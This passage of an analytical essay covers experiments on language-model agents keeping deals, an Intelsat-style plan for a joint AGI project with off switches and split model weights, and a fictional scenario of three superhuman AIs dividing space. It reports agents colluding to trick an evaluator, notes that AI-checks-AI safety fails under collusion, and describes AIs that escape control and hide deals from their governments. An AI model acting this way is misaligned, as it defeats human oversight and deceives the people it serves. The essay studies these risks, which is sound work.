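The exception is a device so simple that anyone can see what it will do. Leskelä's example is the Soviet system that was apparently designed to launch nuclear missiles in response to sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Such devices suit destructive threats much better than complicated agreements. Long before an agent can prove that it will honour a detailed power-sharing deal, it might therefore be able to build a machine that destroys the complex if its rival crosses a line. Such devices can also go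 wrong, and unusual weather has contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons.

### What happens when today's models make deals

Wyse and colleagues released a test called CT-Bench in July 2026. Two language-model agents cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. Agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break those promises.

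Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to make 32% of the chip transfers they had promised, either by choice or because they had run out of the chips they needed. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Agents could also negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate AI model turned the terms into code, the game transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. This raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model decided before each move whether the contract covered it. On boards where neither agent could reach the goal alone, the share of games in which both got there was:

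| Type of agreement | Both agents reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts probably did worse because they discouraged further trade. Each agent needed two chips from the other, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of them on average, so the agents usually had to make more deals during the game. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer deals and nearly always cited the contract when they turned one down. Apparently, an incomplete agreement can be worse than no agreement if the parties treat it as complete.

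On boards where only one agent needed help, contracts written in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agents may have failed to see how to use their advantage. All six models date from 2025, and more capable ones might demand more from weaker agents.

*CoopEval* (2026) lets agents choose the mechanism that will bind them. Each agent designs a contract, or a mediator whose full plan is public, and then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. A random draw breaks ties. If each of two agents approved only its own proposal, the draw would decide, and outside an experiment the loser might refuse to accept the result.

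Other experiments have let language models play games with visible programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time without the names and comments that might have given the answer away. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

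Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other, with the same payoffs as in the table above. After each of ten matches, the agents saw their opponent's program and could revise their own. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the honest ones but didn't do much better than their opponents overall.

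In a simulation where more successful types spread, both honest and deceptive populations could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents whose only goal was their score took over. Honest agents may have done well in the prisoner's dilemma because effective cooperative strategies for it are simple and widely published. After the first match, the programs also relied less on reading their opponent's code, so later cooperation may have come more from experience than from transparency.

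*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly has language models read one another's strategies approximately, so formal proofs aren't needed. This might be good enough for small, repeated deals, but it would be much riskier where one mistake could be fatal, as in the example where B had to catch about 98% of swaps.

None of these experiments can show whether agents that hold real power would keep their promises. In CT-Bench, the game enforced the contracts, and the agents could not interfere. An agent that controlled half of the data-centre complex might be able to switch off the machine that enforced the deal. The players also couldn't copy themselves, run a hidden program or eliminate their opponent, and they lost only points if they made a bad deal.

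There is some evidence of cooperation outside such games. According to Duclaux and colleagues, METR and OpenAI reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without authorisation to trick an evaluator, and that some had ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents shared a goal, so their behaviour doesn't show whether rivals could trust each other.

Duclaux and colleagues consider this kind of cooperation dangerous, because many safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another and would fail if the systems colluded. They suggest controlling how much agents can learn about each other. But if two agents had already escaped human control, keeping them ignorant of each other could make a war between them more likely.

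## A joint AI project and a treaty among AI agents, assessed step by step

Two documents from 2026 describe shared control of powerful AI in enough detail to assess. One is a draft treaty under which allied governments would build AI together, and the other is a story in which three AIs divide outer space. Neither is evidence that such a deal would last, because no government has adopted the draft and the story is fictional. We can still work out what the terms would allow each party to do.

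### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and its members would stop training the most advanced models outside it.

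Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the idea behind it. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would get real influence over only a few decisions. The main terms are:

- There are nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.
- The United States holds 52% of the shares and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Countries that don't train frontier models without permission share 10%. Other countries and companies can buy the last 23% in stages.
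- Votes follow shares, but companies don't get any votes.
- Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.
- Half of the computing power is in the United States and half is in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine have access to off switches.
- The founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them must agree before anyone can decrypt the model.
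- New terms replace these within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner.

This is a case of governments sharing AI. They would choose the AI's goals and could shut it down, so they would probably prevail if it disagreed with them. Their weak point is that officials may not understand a superintelligence's work well enough to judge it.

### Who can pass or block a decision

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%.

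Passing a major decision is harder. Suppose every share carries a vote and the eight smaller founders have equal shares, a little under 2% each. The nine founders together have 67%, just above two thirds. If only six of them agree, including the United States, they have about 61% and need about 5% more from other countries.

Any four of the smaller founders could block a major decision, even though they have only 7.5% of the votes. The countries outside the founding group have 33% between them, just short of the third they would need to block one. China could join and buy shares, but it could never block anything without a founder's help.

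These sums change if some shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5%. The same might be true before anyone bought the 23%. In either case, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes by itself, and the only remaining check would be that five other founders must agree.

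MacAskill's appendix rewrites the proposal as a plain-English treaty but omits the rule about six founders. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so without that rule the United States could sometimes amend it alone. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants major decisions to meaningfully limit American power.

The list of major decisions also has gaps. It includes releasing or deploying a model, but not training one. If AI research speeds up sharply, the most important events may happen inside the project before it deploys anything. Approving a member's own large training runs isn't on the list either, so the United States could approve its own. It would have to accept oversight meant to stop the resulting model from automating AI research, but it could veto any action against itself because enforcing the agreement is a major decision.

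### Nine off switches and a divided model

MacAskill includes the off switches in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. He doesn't say whether one founder could use them alone.

Suppose any one of the nine founders could trigger a shutdown alone, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of misusing that power. The chance of no misuse in ten years would be 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one misuse would be about 60%. If a shutdown instead required two founders, and misuse required two of them to attempt it in the same year, the ten-year risk would fall to about 3%.

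A stricter rule also makes the switches less useful in a real emergency. Suppose the United States did seize the project, and each of the other eight founders had an independent 50% chance of daring to respond. The chance of a shutdown would be:

- 99.6% if one founder is enough
- 96.5% if two must act
- 14% if six must act

Requiring two founders for a shutdown looks much better than requiring one or six. But the figures are invented, and the founders' decisions wouldn't be independent, because an American threat might frighten all eight and one cyberattack might trigger several switches. American soldiers could also disable the switches at the sites on US territory unless the shutdown took effect first.

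MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would accept this more easily because it is a much weaker arrangement than shared switches. If each founder owned chips in proportion to its share in the project, a small founder could destroy about 2% of them, and all eight small founders together could destroy 15%.

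The same source suggests dividing the model with Shamir's Secret Sharing, the points-on-a-line method, although requiring six holders would mean using points on a curve instead. Any four founders could keep the model locked. Six founders could also unlock it without the United States, even though they couldn't outvote it on anything, and the United States might object to that too.

The division wouldn't stop the United States from copying the decrypted weights of models running on its soil unless the other founders could secure the sites against it.

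### How well the original Intelsat fits

Intelsat is the best precedent for this project. The United States had a large technical lead in satellites and could have built a network alone, but chose to share one with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces this choice to the Cold War. American leaders wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a network that looked like an American possession would have served those goals less well.

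The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. But the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required important decisions to have the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. For some decisions, this fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, enough to pass those decisions with the United States, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them permanently.

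This rule is better than the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's draft because under it the largest member always needs allies, however big its share. It would also remove the problem with shares that carry no votes.

Intelsat also started with temporary terms. The members hoped to replace them by 1970, but the permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. The temporary terms stayed in force until then, so the delay left no gap. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

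The precedent is weakest at this point. According to Forethought, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was trading influence it would probably lose anyway for control over the early decisions. Five years after AGI, the American lead might be overwhelming, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade. This is Fearon's commitment problem with the United States as the rising side. It could sincerely promise in 2030 to renegotiate, then have no reason in 2037 to give anything up.

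MacAskill sets a deadline but doesn't say what happens if the members miss it. If the old terms continue, the United States can keep its majority by refusing to agree. If they lapse, the ban on training outside the project ends too, which helps whoever is ahead. An automatic cut in the American share would be a better default, though the United States might ignore it. The proposal also has no terms for leaving, whereas Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice, so it is unclear what would happen to a departing founder's off switch and its part of the model.

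The case for temporary terms is still strong. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain enough power to become a world government in practice, and that people would design a better one after more thought and with AI's help. It also recommends keeping each country's votes fixed, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. MacAskill's draft would allow this to a small extent, since half of the 10% for countries in good standing depends on population.

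If the project could become a world government, its stakes are far higher than Intelsat's. Intelsat's original members planned to spend about $200 million on a network for telephone calls and television, and their armed forces built separate systems for secret communications. An AGI project could produce the weapons that its members and rivals fear, while Intelsat gave no one a way to conquer another member.

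The United States needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips for AI, which gives allies an advantage they lacked in the 1960s. At that time it needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies, but not foreign satellites. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, so one of the most important suppliers would have no founder's veto or off switch. The suppliers' leverage would also fade once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. Delivering chips in instalments would preserve that leverage for longer, provided no instalment was large enough to let the United States finish the project alone.

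The draft's biggest omission is a settlement with China. The nine founders are allies, so the draft shares power among countries that are unlikely to fight one another. China would get a small role, some of the profits and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. If it doubted the promise, it would have the same reason to sabotage the project as any state facing a rival's bid for dominance. China would need some way to inspect the project and punish any breach of the promise.

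MacAskill considers the project only tentatively desirable and expects many of the details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power. He has grown more hesitant since first writing the draft, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

### Three AIs divide space

The second document is AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It is set in 2027 and 2028 and has three AI parties:

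- Deep-2 runs much of China's AI research and has the trust of the Chinese leadership, but secretly has goals of its own.
- Agent-4 escaped from an American company and now runs in more than a dozen countries. Its goals also conflict with those of people.
- Elara-3 is well aligned and acts for the United States and its allies.

In the deal, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also gets Earth. The three AIs then build a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms-control treaty between countries and, secretly, the division of space.

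People keep control on only one side of this case. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House decides whether to accept, though it relies heavily on Elara-3's advice. Deep-2 makes its own bargain and hides it from the government that thinks it is in charge. We can therefore learn something about one party from precedents about governments, but very little about the other two.

### Why each side accepts

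Deep-2 and Agent-4 think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has far more computing power and would use it to improve Elara-3. If they value every part of space equally, fighting is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 10% of space, and the deal gives them 75%.

Elara-3's reason for settling for a quarter is less obvious, because its side would probably win a war. According to AI Futures Project, Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a guaranteed smaller share to risking everything.

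Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, 1 − e^(−sx), whether this caution alone justifies the deal depends on how productive AI makes resources. Suppose the deal divides everything and gives people a quarter. If AI makes resources ten times as productive (s = 10), that quarter gives people a welfare of 0.92, while a 90% chance of having it all is worth 0.90, so they would accept the deal even if war killed nobody. If resources are only three times as productive, a quarter gives 0.53 and the gamble is worth 0.86. The deal would then make sense only if the war itself would be terrible, as it would be in this scenario.

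With the higher figure, people would accept any share above 23%, and the two hostile AIs would accept any share above 10%. The agreed split therefore gives the AIs almost everything the two sides had to bargain over. The scenario is at least consistent here, because Deep-2 and Agent-4 expect to become irrelevant without a deal. They have less to lose, so they are less afraid of destruction and can bargain harder.

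Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the backing of China, which is much stronger than any country hosting Agent-4. Until then, the two had cooperated because neither could seize power without the other.

A reader of the scenario objected that the hostile AIs would have to reveal their hidden weapons to make their threat believable, which would help people defend themselves. The scenario's main author replied on the AI Futures Project page that without a deal the AIs would attack at once, leaving too little time to prepare. That is a reasonable answer if the weapons are ready, but it also means that everyone is hours away from war during the negotiations.

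### The year before the new chips

Consensus-1 can enforce the deal only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs plan to make new chips that can't run anything else, but producing enough takes almost a year. Until then, the parties have to rely on cruder methods:

1. Countries switch off about 90% of the computing power used for AI.
2. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use them for training, and inspectors from several countries watch the sites.
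3. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips and hope to keep them below 5% of the total.
4. The United States carries out mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't making more biological weapons.
5. Later in the year, tamper-resistant devices show what each server is doing, and countries can reconnect the cables.

Turning off so many chips makes the secret ones more important. If 5% of the world's chips are secret and only 10% still run legally, the secret chips have half as much computing power as all the legal ones. Their cables are also intact, so they can train new models. If inspectors miss a small share of the world's chips, one party could therefore pull ahead while the others obey the rules.

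The biological weapons are a similar problem. The surveillance is meant to stop the stockpile from growing, but Agent-4 keeps the weapons it already has. This may help the deal survive, because the United States still has a reason not to cheat. But the treaty also depends on mutual threats until Consensus-1 is ready, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the treaty could collapse at any time.

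Once Consensus-1 runs most of the chips, the parties have to trust its goals. They designed it together, but alignment is difficult even for them, and they are only fairly certain that it will honour the split. Elara-3 also has to worry that Deep-2 and Agent-4, who are partners, could try to bias the design against it. If any of the three is much better than the others at hiding a flaw, joint design won't protect them.

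### What people know and whether they can change the deal

Most people know about the arms-control treaty and the plan for Consensus-1 to enforce it, but only top US government officials know that it will also divide space. The official story is that fears about Agent-4 were exaggerated. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their host governments nothing about the division.

Other countries have reason to be suspicious because the United States appears to be giving up its lead for very little. The main author thinks they would sign anyway, because their alternatives are war or domination by an American superintelligence, and because several extremely persuasive AIs want them to agree. The Chinese leadership is harmed most by its ignorance, because Elara-3 later helps to overthrow it and Deep-2 does not protect it.

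People therefore consent to a treaty without knowing its most important term. Every government except the American one has lost control before it signs, if the test of control is whether people know enough to judge the AI's advice.

The scenario has no procedure for changing the division. A temporary ban on AI research is replaced by a speed limit, but people lose three quarters of space permanently. If they discovered in 2060 that Deep-2 had exaggerated its weapons, they would have no way to reopen the deal. But if any party could reopen it at will, whoever had become strongest could use that right to demand more. The parties might allow changes only if all of them agreed, or set dates for reviewing everything except a guaranteed minimum for each side.

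### The authors' doubts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the move from upheaval to a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises about AI. But he thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war.

The main author thinks the deal could plausibly hold or fail, and chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. He is more optimistic about alignment than most of his colleagues, which matters because the settlement depends on one well-aligned AI. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect a real feature of such bargains or his own lack of imagination, since he took the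 idea of Consensus-1 from an earlier scenario by the same group. The crude methods of the first year work only because people in the story had already invested in the technology.

AI Futures Project isn't recommending this treaty. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### The best precedent and what it lacks

The closest precedent for this settlement is a negotiated end to a civil war. The main author compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey so that their neighbours can't rob them. The three AIs are most vulnerable before Consensus-1 is ready. At the equivalent stage in the civil wars Walter studied, the enemies needed an outside guarantor, but nobody outside this deal is strong enough to be one.

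The precedent is of little use once Consensus-1 is in place. A new government after a civil war still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and former enemies can refuse to serve it, whereas Consensus-1 needs chips and electricity and eventually controls most of the chips. The New Hebrides may be a better guide to how the deal treats people, since that arrangement also left out the inhabitants. They eventually got out of it by voting, but people under Consensus-1 might not be able to.

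The table compares both documents against the six supports. The replacements are suggestions based on the problems above, and none has a record of working at this scale.

| Support | Joint AI project | Treaty among three AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of rulers | Present, but a new US president would inherit any lead the project had created. Automatic changes in voting shares could help. | Present only on the American side. Fixed review dates could replace it. |
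| Dependence on other people | The United States needs allied suppliers at first. Delivering chips in instalments could prolong this. | The AIs need human data centres at first, but less and less later. Each party could keep some hardware that the others can't switch off. |
| Modest stakes | Missing, since the project might end up governing the world. Guaranteed benefits for outsiders would reduce what they could lose. | Missing, since the parties are dividing most of the universe. A guaranteed minimum would help a cautious party more than one that always wants more. |
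| No gain from striking first | Weak, because the United States could seize the sites and China could sabotage them. Off switches that need two founders would address the first danger, and inspections open to China would address the second. | Weak until the new chips arrive. The parties would need to find hidden chips and verify the destruction of biological weapons. |
| Outside guarantor | Missing. A joint threat by suppliers to stop deliveries is a partial replacement while the United States still needs more chips. | Missing in the first year. Consensus-1 then replaces it, but only if its design is sound. |
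| Institutions that make promises credible | Partly present, but the United States can veto enforcement. Intelsat's voting rule and a ban on voting in one's own case would strengthen them. | Missing at first, then very strong and perhaps impossible to correct. Consensus-1 would need joint testing and a way to amend its terms. |
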